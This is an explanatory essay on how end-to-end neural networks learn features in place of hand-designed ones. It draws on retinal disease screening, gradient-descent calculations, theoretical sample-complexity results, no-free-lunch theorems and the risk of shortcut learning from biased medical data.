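# Learned features in end-to-end models: how they replace domain knowledge, and when they inherit the biases of medical data

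## From hand-designed features to end-to-end training

In machine learning, a feature is a quantity that a model uses to make its prediction, computed from raw input such as the pixels of a photograph or the samples of a sound recording. For decades, engineers wrote the formula for each feature by hand, usually with advice from someone who knew the subject, and the learning algorithm decided only how much weight each feature got. In deep learning, the dominant approach to image recognition since 2012, the algorithm also learns the formulas from data. End-to-end training means adjusting all stages of a model together, from raw input to final output, to reduce a single measure of error.

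End-to-end training spares experts a great deal of work designing features by hand. But it also leaves it unclear which patterns a model relies on, and in medicine some of those patterns may come from the scanner or the hospital instead of the disease.

### Reading a retina with hand-written rules

Engineers have tried both approaches on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Diabetes can damage the retina's small blood vessels, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause permanent blindness, but doctors can treat it if they catch it early. Many places where diabetes is common lack specialists who can detect the condition. Google Research's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* cites this shortage as a reason to automate detection.

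The signs are fairly concrete. *EAD-Net*, a paper on software that outlines them, lists microaneurysms (small red dots where a capillary wall bulges, the earliest visible sign), haemorrhages (irregular red patches where microaneurysms have burst) and hard exudates (bright yellow fatty deposits with sharp edges).

A hand-designed system has a separate procedure for each feature. SmartEye, described in *The diagnostic accuracy of an intelligent and automated fundus disease image assessment*, first adjusts the colour and brightness of every photograph to reference values. It then traces the vessels by brightness and colour, and locates the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by its brightness, its shape and the direction of the vessels around it. It detects small red lesions with a rule based on shape, large red lesions with a rule based on colour, and exudates with a third rule.

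The outputs of such procedures are the features. Hajeb Mohammad Alipour, Rabbani and Akhlaghi (2012), in *Diabetic Retinopathy Grading by Digital Curvelet Transform*, reduced each eye to six numbers, among them the area of the blood vessels, the total count of microaneurysms and the area of the exudates. They fed the six to a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories and that learns from graded examples. The simplest kind of classifier computes a weighted sum,

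*score = w₁ × (vessel area) + w₂ × (microaneurysm count) + w₃ × (exudate area) + …*

and refers the patient to a specialist if the score passes a threshold. (Theirs was a more flexible kind, a support vector machine.) Learning sets the *w*'s and nothing else. If the vessel-tracing step goes wrong, the microaneurysm count goes wrong with it, because the program removes the vessels before it counts the dots, and no amount of training in the classifier repairs the tracing.

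Niemeijer, Abràmoff and Van Ginneken, in *Information Fusion for Diabetic Retinopathy CAD in Digital Color Fundus Photographs*, combined the outputs of several detection programs and tested the result on 15,000 examinations. Their best version reached an AUC of 0.881. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so this system ranked a diseased eye above a healthy one about 88 times in 100. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

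Each number in such a system has a name, and an ophthalmologist can check the count against the photograph. But a sign that nobody thought to program cannot affect the prediction.

### One network from pixels to grade

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, mostly at Google, replaced the separate detectors with one neural network trained to produce a diagnosis from pixels. A neural network is a large mathematical function built in layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The outputs are called learned features, and all the features at a given layer form a representation (or embedding) of the image. In this network, early layers combined neighbouring pixels into local features, and later layers merged those into features of the whole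 photograph. Training determined the values of its 22 million adjustable weights, so nobody had to choose them by hand.

Training consists of small corrections, repeated many times. The network grades a photograph. A formula compares its output with the grade the doctors gave and returns a single number, the training loss, which is large when the two disagree. For every weight, calculus then gives the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss, and the algorithm moves the weight a little that way:

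*new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss rises with that weight)*

This is gradient descent. At no point does anyone supply a definition of a microaneurysm.

A function with 22 million weights can fit the peculiarities of its training photographs, so a low loss on those photographs is weak evidence that it will work on new patients. Researchers therefore adjust the weights using a training set, then evaluate the model on a separate test set. Gulshan and colleagues also held back a fifth of their development images to make decisions such as when to stop training.

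Their development data consisted of 128,175 images from EyePACS, a source of screening photographs in the United States, and from three eye hospitals in India. A group of 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees labelled the images, with three to seven grades for each. The main target was "referable" disease, meaning retinopathy of at least moderate severity or signs of swelling at the macula, the centre of the retina. Trial runs on smaller samples suggested that performance levelled off at around 60,000 images.

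The group tested the trained model on two other collections. EyePACS-1 held new images from the same American source. Messidor-2 came from three French hospitals that had supplied no training data, so testing on it was an external validation. The AUC was 0.991 on the 8,788 American images clear enough to grade and 0.990 on the 1,745 French ones.

At a threshold suited to screening, the network caught 96.1% of the referable French images and wrongly flagged about 6% of the others. An earlier system caught 96.8% on the same collection but wrongly flagged about 41% of the others. The comparison is rough because the studies used different reference grades, but grading alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap in false positives. Both systems were tested on stored photographs, and retinal screening is harder in working clinics, as later experience in Thailand showed.

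Ophthalmologists' votes set the reference standard. An image counted as referable if at least half of the seven or eight ophthalmologists who graded it judged it so, and on EyePACS-1 all eight agreed on only 19.6% of the referable cases. An AUC of 0.99 therefore measures how closely the model matches the majority opinion of doctors, which is close to, but not the same as, the presence of disease.

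### The weak claim and the strong claim

Results like these support the claim that learning removes the need to specify features or, in a stronger form, the need for domain knowledge, meaning what experts in a field know about which patterns matter and why. The two forms of the claim are easy to confuse.

In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) described feature engineering as a way to use human ingenuity to make up for a weakness in learning algorithms. They wanted algorithms "less dependent" on it, partly so that people could build new applications faster. In place of specific domain knowledge, they proposed generic assumptions about the world, such as that similar inputs usually call for similar outputs, that abstract concepts build on simpler ones, and that only a few of the possible factors matter for any one observation. They thought the first assumption was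 not enough on its own, because a learner that relies only on it needs examples of every bend in the function it is fitting, and the number of bends can grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors.

In the same year, a result in image recognition gave the argument strong support. Until then, hand-designed features had been a key element of almost all computer vision, according to *From handcrafted to deep local features* (Csurka, Dance and Humenberger, 2018). One of the most widely used, SIFT, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each by recording which way the brightness changes in a four-by-four grid of cells. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network, now known as AlexNet, that used no hand-designed features. It had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million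 labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, starting from nearly raw pixel values. A version of it won that year's ImageNet contest. The right label was missing from its five best guesses on 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that a leading conference had once rejected a neural-network paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Their answer comes close to saying that learning can replace domain knowledge: given enough data and computation, "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks with many noisy cues. Yet they conceded in the original paper's introduction that even ImageNet is too small to specify the problem of recognising objects, and that the model needs "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for the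 missing data. AlexNet got that knowledge mainly from convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the image.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's (2015) review in *Nature* is similarly ambiguous. They said that designing good feature extractors by hand takes considerable engineering skill and domain expertise, but "this can all be avoided" if a general-purpose procedure learns the features. This could mean only that feature extractors no longer need to be designed by hand, or more broadly that domain expertise is no longer needed either. The broader reading is hard to reconcile with their later explanation of convolutional networks, which relies on design ideas that exploit known properties of images and other natural signals.

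Sutton (2019) made the boldest version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, which describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision over 70 years of research. Researchers build in what they know about the subject, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs. Even in Sutton's account, a little built-in knowledge survives, since modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

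This is persuasive as history, but it is harder to apply to medicine, because two things that hold in chess and Go do not hold in a clinic. The rules of a game determine the correct score for every outcome without human labor, so a program can generate as many examples as its computing budget allows. In medicine, somebody has to examine each retina, and cheaper computation does not lower the cost of hiring 54 doctors to do it. A Go program also plays the same game after training as during it, while a medical model is later used with other cameras and other patients.

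The retinal network supports the weak claim but not the strong one. Nobody wrote a formula for a microaneurysm, but ophthalmologists supplied the labels, following an international severity scale. Their working definition of referable swelling was any hard exudate within one disc diameter of the macula, a rule much like those in the older programs. The expert knowledge had moved from the software to the labels. The designers also still chose the data, network and loss.

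### Bias, artefacts and shortcuts

"Bias" has two technical meanings here. One is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Convolution, for example, favours features that work the same way wherever they occur in an image. Every method needs such a preference, because many rules fit any finite set of examples.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the setting where people will use the model. Gulshan and colleagues deliberately introduced one by oversampling abnormal images for development. As a result, 28.1% of the development images they assessed for referable disease had it, compared with 7.8% in EyePACS-1, a random sample from ordinary screening.

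Suppose a hospital eye clinic and a village screening van both supply photographs for training, and the hospital's camera leaves a faint green rim around each picture. The rim is an artefact, a pattern that comes from how people made or recorded the data, not from the patient's condition.

Suppose also that the hospital sees sicker patients. The place of examination is then a confounder, a variable related to both the input and the label that creates a correlation between them. It affects both how the picture looks and how likely the patient is to have retinopathy, so green rims and retinopathy tend to occur together although neither causes the other.

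For a model trained on these pictures, the rim is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data, but not through the relation the designers wanted the model to learn. The number of microaneurysms, which is tied to the label by that relation, would be a core feature. The rule "green rim, so refer" is a shortcut, a decision rule based on spurious features that works on familiar data and fails when conditions change. It would fail once the van started using the hospital's old camera. Until then, a test set drawn at random from the same two sources would make the rule look accurate, which is why external validation matters.

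Gulshan and colleagues used images from hundreds of clinics and a range of cameras to lower the risk that the network relied on "anomalies in data acquisition", and the French result is evidence against it using any rule as crude as the green rim. They thought the network probably responded to the familiar lesions but might also have used signs that doctors had never noticed, and they wrote that "the exact features being used are still unknown". Nobody had needed to specify the features in order to train the network, so there was no specification to check it against.

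## How training finds useful features without being told what to look for

Training gave the retinal network features that separate diseased eyes from healthy ones. A network small enough to work through on paper shows most of how gradient descent finds such features.

### One gradient step by hand

A two-layer network with m hidden units computes

*f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)*

Here x is the list of inputs. Hidden unit j has its own list of first-layer weights, wⱼ, and wⱼ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. The non-linear function σ bends that sum, and the second-layer weight aⱼ sets how much the unit adds to the output. Each σ(wⱼ·x) is a learned feature. A common loss is half the average squared error over the n training examples:

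*L = (1/2n) × sum of (f(x) − y)²*

Suppose a network is trained on four photographs of eyes, each described by three inputs. The input x₁ is 1 if the photograph contains small red dots and −1 if it does not, x₂ is 1 for a right eye and −1 for a left, and x₃ is 1 for a morning appointment and −1 for an afternoon one. The label y is 1 if doctors would refer the patient and −1 if they would not. The network receives these numbers without being told what they represent.

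| Photograph | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y | y × x₁ | y × x₂ | y × x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Give the network two hidden units, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1 held fixed. Let σ be tanh, an S-shaped curve with value 0 and slope 1 at zero, and start every first-layer weight at zero. By the chain rule, the rate at which the loss rises with the weight from input k to unit j is the average, over the photographs, of

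*(f(x) − y) × aⱼ × σ′(wⱼ·x) × xₖ*

The factors are the current error, the unit's second-layer weight, the slope of σ at the unit's current sum, and the input. At the start, the output is 0 and the slope is 1 for every photograph, so the expression reduces to −aⱼ times the average of y × xₖ, which is the bottom row of the table. With a step size of 0.5, the first unit's weights move from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0) and the second unit's move to (−0.5, 0, 0). The output for a photograph with dots is now 0.92, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.003.

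Because the labels here average zero, the average of y × xₖ is the covariance of input k with the label. The first step therefore gives each input a weight proportional to this covariance. Suppose photograph B had shown a right eye. Then x₂ would match the label in three of the four photographs, the average of y × x₂ would be 0.5, and x₂ would get a weight of 0.25, half that of the dots. In photograph C, where x₂ does not match the label, this weight would pull the output away from the right answer. A second step would reduce that error by cutting the weight on x₂ to about 0.13, while the weight on x₁ would hardly change.

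Real networks start from small random weights, so their units move in different directions and can become different features. The core of the calculation still applies to them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, show that while the second-layer weights are small, one example changes a unit's weights by roughly y × σ′(w·x) × x.

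Chance errors become a problem when there are thousands of inputs. In a sample of n examples, an irrelevant input's average typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. Across d inputs, the squares of these errors add up to about d/n. Bruna and Hsu (2025) derive this ratio for the average of y × x in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* and conclude that the true direction stands out once there are many more examples than inputs.

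### Frozen and trained first layers

Now suppose the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the second. One hidden unit might compute σ(0.3x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 0.5x₃), which mixes the dots with the side of the face and the hour. Training then has to combine many such units so that the unwanted parts cancel.

As *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) points out, a model that learns only the final weights on fixed random features is a kernel method. It predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples or, equivalently, from a weighted sum of features that do not change during training. The older retinal programs also learned only the final weights, but they used features chosen by an expert rather than random ones.

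*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) tests the effect of training the first layer. It compares two networks trained to tell whether celebrities in photographs are wearing glasses, identical except that one had its first layer frozen. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the fully trained network made significantly fewer errors on new ones. A map of how much first-layer weight each pixel carried showed the outline of a pair of glasses for the fully trained network, but only the initial noise for the frozen one.

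Training every weight does not guarantee that the features change much. In a very wide network with certain starting weights, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a kernel method throughout training, which theorists call lazy training. Practical networks usually do better. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, cite an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in which the kernel version lost more than 20% in test accuracy compared with a well-trained deep network.

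### A formula for what the weights pick out

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed a general description of the weights in a trained layer. They call it the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of an answer:

*WᵀW ∝ (1/n) × Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ*

- W is the layer's table of weights, with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each number entering the layer. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. In the product WᵀW, the k-th entry on the diagonal is the total squared weight that the layer puts on input k, and the other entries show which inputs its units weight together.
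- hᵢ is the list of numbers entering the layer when the network processes training example i. For the first layer this is the raw input.
- f here means the part of the network from this layer to the output. ∇f(hᵢ) is its gradient, a column of rates at which the output changes as each number in hᵢ changes.
- ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ is the outer product, a square table that holds the product of every pair of those rates. Σᵢ and 1/n average it over the n training examples, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

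The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product, so under the ansatz, a layer puts most weight on the inputs whose changes would most alter the prediction.

The toy network satisfies it exactly. In the version where x₂ matched the label three times out of four, the first unit's weights after one step are (0.5, 0.25, 0) and the second unit's are (−0.5, −0.25, 0). The entries of WᵀW for x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0.25 in the first row and 0.25 and 0.125 in the second, a ratio of 4:2:2:1. The gradient at every photograph is a multiple of (2, 1, 0), so its outer product has entries in the same ratio.

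For a broader test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, where each example is a row of measurements. After training, the median correlation between the two sides of the formula was above 0.85. On four face-recognition tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97.

Some of that agreement is unavoidable. The output depends on hᵢ only through the weighted sums in W, so by the chain rule every gradient is Wᵀ times another factor. Under the ansatz, the later layers also respond roughly evenly to the hidden units, which does not follow from the chain rule.

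The proofs cover much less than the experiments. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the relation for a single training example and for a single gradient step on any number of examples, both with the layer's weights starting at zero and the later layers fixed. They also proved it for some two-layer linear networks (those without σ), and for networks with random later layers in the limit of infinite width. The proofs don't cover the networks people use, which are non-linear and train all their layers over many steps.

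Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) extended the earlier proofs in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, showing that in linear networks with L layers and suitably balanced starting weights, WᵀW equals the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L. They also found a simple non-linear network for which the relation fails for every power. Its target function is max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), and each input has its own hidden unit, so WᵀW has zeros off the diagonal. But both units are active on a quarter of the examples, so the average gradient outer product has non-zero off-diagonal entries, which no power removes.

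*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) derives a replacement for the ansatz from weight decay, which is used in most training and shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When training has settled, this shrinkage and the updates that fit the data must cancel, so a weight stays nonzero only where those updates keep offsetting the shrinkage. An exact formula for WᵀW follows from this balance. On a dataset built to separate the two formulas, the new one matched the trained weights with a similarity of 0.994, compared with less than 0.07 for the ansatz. But the new formula describes the end of training, and for most of the run before that it correlates poorly with the weights.

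So the ansatz is a good approximation with known exceptions. Mikhail Belkin, who helped develop it, claims only that it explains "at least some" of how networks focus selectively, in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?*

If reweighting inputs by their influence is what makes learned features useful, adding it to a method that lacks it should help. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this with a kernel method. They fitted it, computed its average gradient outer product, used the result to stretch the influential inputs and shrink the others, and repeated these steps. Average accuracy on the 121 tasks rose modestly, from 83.76% to 85.37%, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues found nearly the same gain when they repeated the comparison. The unmodified kernel had already beaten ordinary neural networks, which averaged 79.37%. The tables had about 29 columns on average, and finding the relevant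 inputs helps less when there are so few.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) works out how the features change at each step in a linear version of this loop. With unlimited data, the first update finds the relevant directions exactly, and later updates only change how much weight each one gets. With n examples and d inputs, the learned features stay within about √(d/n) of the course they would follow with unlimited data, even though every round reuses the same examples.

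### How much data a learned feature saves

The savings are much larger when there are many inputs and few of them matter. In what statisticians call a single-index model, the label depends on d inputs through one weighted sum, y = g(u·x), where u is a hidden direction and g is a polynomial of degree p. Theorists usually assume that the inputs are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, so the inputs alone contain no information about u.

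A kernel method with no preferred direction needs about dᵖ examples because it has to treat the target as a general polynomial of degree p in d variables, which has on the order of dᵖ coefficients to estimate. A network can instead find the direction u with its first layer and then fit a curve in one variable with its second. The number of examples needed to fit that curve does not depend on d.

Damian and colleagues proved a version of this for a network whose first layer is trained for a single gradient step before the second layer is trained. For r hidden directions, it needs about d²r + drᵖ examples. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) reduced the requirement for one direction to about d examples in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*. No method can do better than that, because u consists of d unknown numbers. The table gives the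 figures for 1,000 inputs and a cubic, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Examples needed | With d = 1,000 and p = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method, fixed features | dᵖ | 1,000,000,000 |
| One first-layer step (Damian and colleagues) | d² + d | about 1,000,000 |
| Many steps, reusing examples (Lee and colleagues) | d | 1,000 |

A billion examples is nearly 8,000 times the number of images Gulshan and colleagues used to develop the retinal network. Photographs are not Gaussian noise, so these numbers do not apply directly to medicine, but they give an idea of how many examples a model can need when its features are fixed without knowing which direction matters.

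Whether gradient descent can find u depends on g. Bruna and Hsu show that the average of y × x points along u with a strength equal to the average slope of g. If g(z) = z², where z stands for u·x, that average slope is zero because z = 2 and z = −2 produce the same label and their contributions cancel. Averages of y times pairs of inputs still reveal u. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, pairs don't reveal it either, but averages of y times three inputs do. Theorists call the smallest number of inputs that works the information exponent, which is 1 for g(z) = z, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. If gradient descent uses each example only once, an information exponent of 3 means it needs about d² examples, or a million when d is 1,000.

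Lee and colleagues got around this by reusing examples. After one step on an example, the unit's weights depend on y. On the next step with that example, y passes through the slope of σ, so the update depends on powers of y as well as on y itself. For z³ − 3z, the average of y × z is 0, but the average of y³ × z is 324, so cubing the label reveals the direction. In their experiment on this target, a network that reused its data reached a low error with roughly d examples. When trained on fresh examples, the same network had not found the direction even with more than d². Their proof covers a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time and uses specially chosen σ functions.

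Finding the direction can also take far fewer examples than predicting well. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, fitted an ordinary kernel method with fixed features and examined its gradients. If the linear part of a cubic target involves the hidden direction, the gradients reveal it with somewhat more than d examples, say d^1.5, or about 32,000 when d is 1,000. The same kernel would still need a billion examples to predict accurately. A model that predicts poorly can therefore still show which inputs matter, which helps explain why the loop of fitting and reweighting works.

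Once a network has found the directions, it can reuse them for new tasks. Damian and colleagues showed that learning a new polynomial of degree p in the same r directions takes only about rᵖ examples, regardless of the number of input variables. For a cubic in three directions, that is 27 examples, ignoring constant factors.

### Several hidden directions

A diagnosis usually depends on more than one quantity. In a multi-index model, the label depends on several hidden directions, and training can find one and miss the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer network can learn most polynomial targets of this kind with about d examples, compared with d² in the 2022 result.

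The proof depends on stopping first-layer training at the right time. Early in training, each step multiplies a unit's weights by a table of averages computed from the data, which amplifies the stronger directions more than the weaker ones. If first-layer training stops too soon, noise from the finite sample still swamps the signal. If it runs too long, every unit lines up with the strongest direction and the others are lost. The right number of steps grows with d. The proof does not cover staircase targets, in which the network can detect one direction only after it has found another.

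*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies how abruptly this learning starts. It predicts the ratios of examples to input variables at which gradient descent starts to learn hidden directions, and compares these predictions with the success rates of trained networks.

These results are about directions, meaning weighted sums of inputs. The presence of a microaneurysm is not a weighted sum of pixels, since it can appear anywhere on the retina. Deeper networks can build features out of other features, and Nichani, Damian and Lee proved a small case of this in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023). Their hidden feature is a quadratic, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the label is a polynomial of degree p in that feature. With d inputs, a three-layer network learns it from about d² examples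 regardless of p, while the existing guarantees for two-layer networks and kernels required more examples as p grew.

Most of these proofs cover networks trained one layer at a time, whereas in practice all layers are usually trained together. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) notes that existing analyses do not fully describe standard training even when the target is a network with two hidden units.

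### Patterns that gradient descent struggles to find

Reusing data helps only if some transformation of the label exposes the direction. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation can achieve, and for polynomials of one direction it is at most 2. Chen and colleagues give a harder example, y = z² × exp(−z²), which has a generative exponent of 4. In general, a target with exponent s (for s of 2 or more) needs about d^(s/2) examples, so this one needs about a million when d is 1,000. Chen and colleagues also designed a gradient-based method that needs only about d^(s/2) examples. A matching lower bound applies to all efficient methods that learn from averages over the data.

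*The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the exponent to several directions. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) takes the optimistic view that, in practice, an exponent of 2 covers "the vast majority of cases of interest" and harder targets are mostly fine-tuned examples.

Parities are the standard hard case. Each input is 1 or −1, and the label y is the product of k of them. With k = 2, y is x₁ × x₂, so y × x₁ equals x₂, which averages zero if 1 and −1 are equally common. The product of y and any other input also averages zero, so the first step of the toy calculation would leave every weight at zero. For larger k, every group of fewer than k inputs is uninformative about the label. Transforming the label does not help with parities or with any yes-or-no diagnosis, because a label with two values still has two values afterwards.

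Small parities are learnable with enough data. Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran the reweighted kernel method on parities of k inputs hidden among 50, using 500 examples for k = 2, 5,000 for k = 3 and 50,000 for k = 4, and it found the relevant inputs each time. They did not measure the minimum sample sizes, but the tenfold increases give a sense of the trend. A parity is linear in arithmetic modulo 2, so each example gives one linear equation, and if the labels contain no errors, solving about as many equations as there are inputs recovers the parity. Gradient descent needs far more examples because it works from averages, which contain almost no information about which inputs are relevant.

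The difficulty also depends on the balance of the data. If x₂ were 1 in three quarters of the examples, y × x₁ would average 0.5, and the first step would give x₁ a substantial weight. Damian and colleagues note that an earlier proof that networks can learn parities relied on this kind of imbalance.

Data can replace an expert's choice of features when the relevant pattern leaves a signal in the average gradient over training examples, which gradient descent follows. The classic signs of retinopathy probably do so easily, since each is more common in diseased eyes. But if several signs were informative only in combination, a model might not learn the combination from any dataset a hospital could afford, even if the signs were present in every photograph, whereas an ophthalmologist who knew the combination could supply it in one line of code.

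## What designers still decide when features are learned

Learning cannot replace domain knowledge entirely, because no single method works on every problem without making assumptions about it. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, though researchers disagree about how much they matter in practice.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved the best-known version in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). It compares algorithms only on inputs missing from the training data, and it counts each prediction as simply right or wrong. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs, with equal weight on each, all algorithms have the same expected error. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) writes this as

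*E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)*

where d is the training set, A and B are any two learning algorithms, and Φ is the error on inputs outside d.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal, but the example works equally well with eyes. Three yes-or-no signs distinguish eight kinds of eye. If the training data covers six of them, there are still four possible ways to label the other two. The table shows the number of errors made by two algorithms that make different predictions about those two kinds.

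| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Algorithm A predicts refer, refer | Algorithm B predicts healthy, refer |
|---|---|---|
| refer, refer | 0 | 1 |
| refer, healthy | 1 | 2 |
| healthy, refer | 1 | 0 |
| healthy, healthy | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of predictions also averages one error in two. Cross-validation, the standard practice of picking whichever algorithm does best on held-out data, does no better on this average than picking the one that does worst.

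This result depends entirely on the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because if every labelling is equally likely, the labels of six kinds of eye carry no information about the seventh. Wolpert uses the assumption to compare algorithms and does not claim that real problems are spread so evenly. Without it, an algorithm's performance still depends on how well its inductive bias matches the problems it is applied to, and the training labels alone cannot show whether the two match.

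### A general preference for simplicity

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but argue that it has little bearing on practice. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost all possible strings of data are incompressible. The chance that a program can shorten a random one by 20 bits is below 1 in 500,000. Real datasets, however, compress well. The theorem therefore averages over datasets that almost never occur, and a learner that prefers simple functions could do well on many real ones.

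Their most striking test used tables of data on subjects such as airline delays. They turned each row into a small image, with one pixel per column of the table, and trained convolutional networks on the images. Neighbouring pixels in such an image have no special connection, so the assumptions behind convolution are wrong, yet the networks predicted well. To explain this, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the trained networks and applied a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

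*error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)*

K is roughly the length of the compressed network in bits, and n is the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits can do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than on training cases. At 10,000 bits, the limit is about 19 points. On the tables, the bound came close to the test error, which suggests that simplicity explains most of the networks' success.

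They argue that even choosing a model needs little expertise. Someone could pick the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, and the chosen model's error on new cases would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples.

Both calculations assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is often doubtful in medicine. Neither would guard against a short rule such as referring every case with a green rim.

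Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument of this kind by pointing out that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems occur, so its success is consistent with the theorem. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how often one preference is enough in practice. They fitted the non-linear function σ to each dataset, which changes how strongly a network favours simple solutions. On four standard image collections, the fitted functions did little better than the ones people already use. On 16 tables of data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests, and fitting σ closed the gap. The best degree of complexity varied from table to table.

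A convolutional network can perform well on tabular data and still be a poor choice for it. Teney and colleagues list shortcuts among the cases where a preference for simplicity is harmful.

### Architecture and scale

Convolution assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a detector useful in one place is useful everywhere. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, removed these assumptions one at a time. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a deep convolutional network reached 88.8% accuracy. Using separate detectors at each position lowered accuracy to 86.1%, and connecting every unit to the whole image lowered it to 64.8%, so most of the benefit came from locality. Neyshabur then trained a shallower, fully connected network with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It reached 85.2%, and its surviving connections were largely local, so training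 had recovered the locality assumption with help from a built-in preference for few weights.

More data can also compensate for a lack of built-in knowledge. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) tested multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no built-in knowledge of images. An MLP would learn equally well if every photograph's pixels were shuffled in the same way. The table compares the paper's best MLPs with ResNet18, a modest convolutional network.

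| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, no earlier training | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| MLP, first trained on about 12 million labelled images | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18, no earlier training | 93.2% | 69.7% |

With enough data, the MLP caught up on the easier task but not on the harder one, where shrunken images also put it at a disadvantage. Twelve million images is more than 90 times the number Gulshan and colleagues had for the retinal network.

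Even this result relied on augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images, here flipped, cropped or blended ones. Removing augmentation from the first round of training cut a smaller MLP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.5% to 69.9%. Giving a flipped copy the same label as the original assumes that flipping does not change what the image shows, so the designers had moved some of the knowledge from the architecture into the data.

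Recent evidence also comes from language models. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small models on seven collections of English, code and mathematics. They first fitted the networks' non-linear functions to one collection, then froze these functions (128 numbers in all) and trained new models with them. The fitted functions almost always did better than the standard ones on the collection they were fitted to. Functions fitted to English also helped with code and did about as well as the standard ones in mathematics. But those fitted to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on English and code, and most did not even help with other types of mathematical question.

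These models had at most 120 million weights, and the gains may not last in much larger ones. The results suggest that no single set of assumptions is best for all data. Training found these functions once somebody had chosen the collection, so the results don't show that a human expert has to supply the right assumptions.

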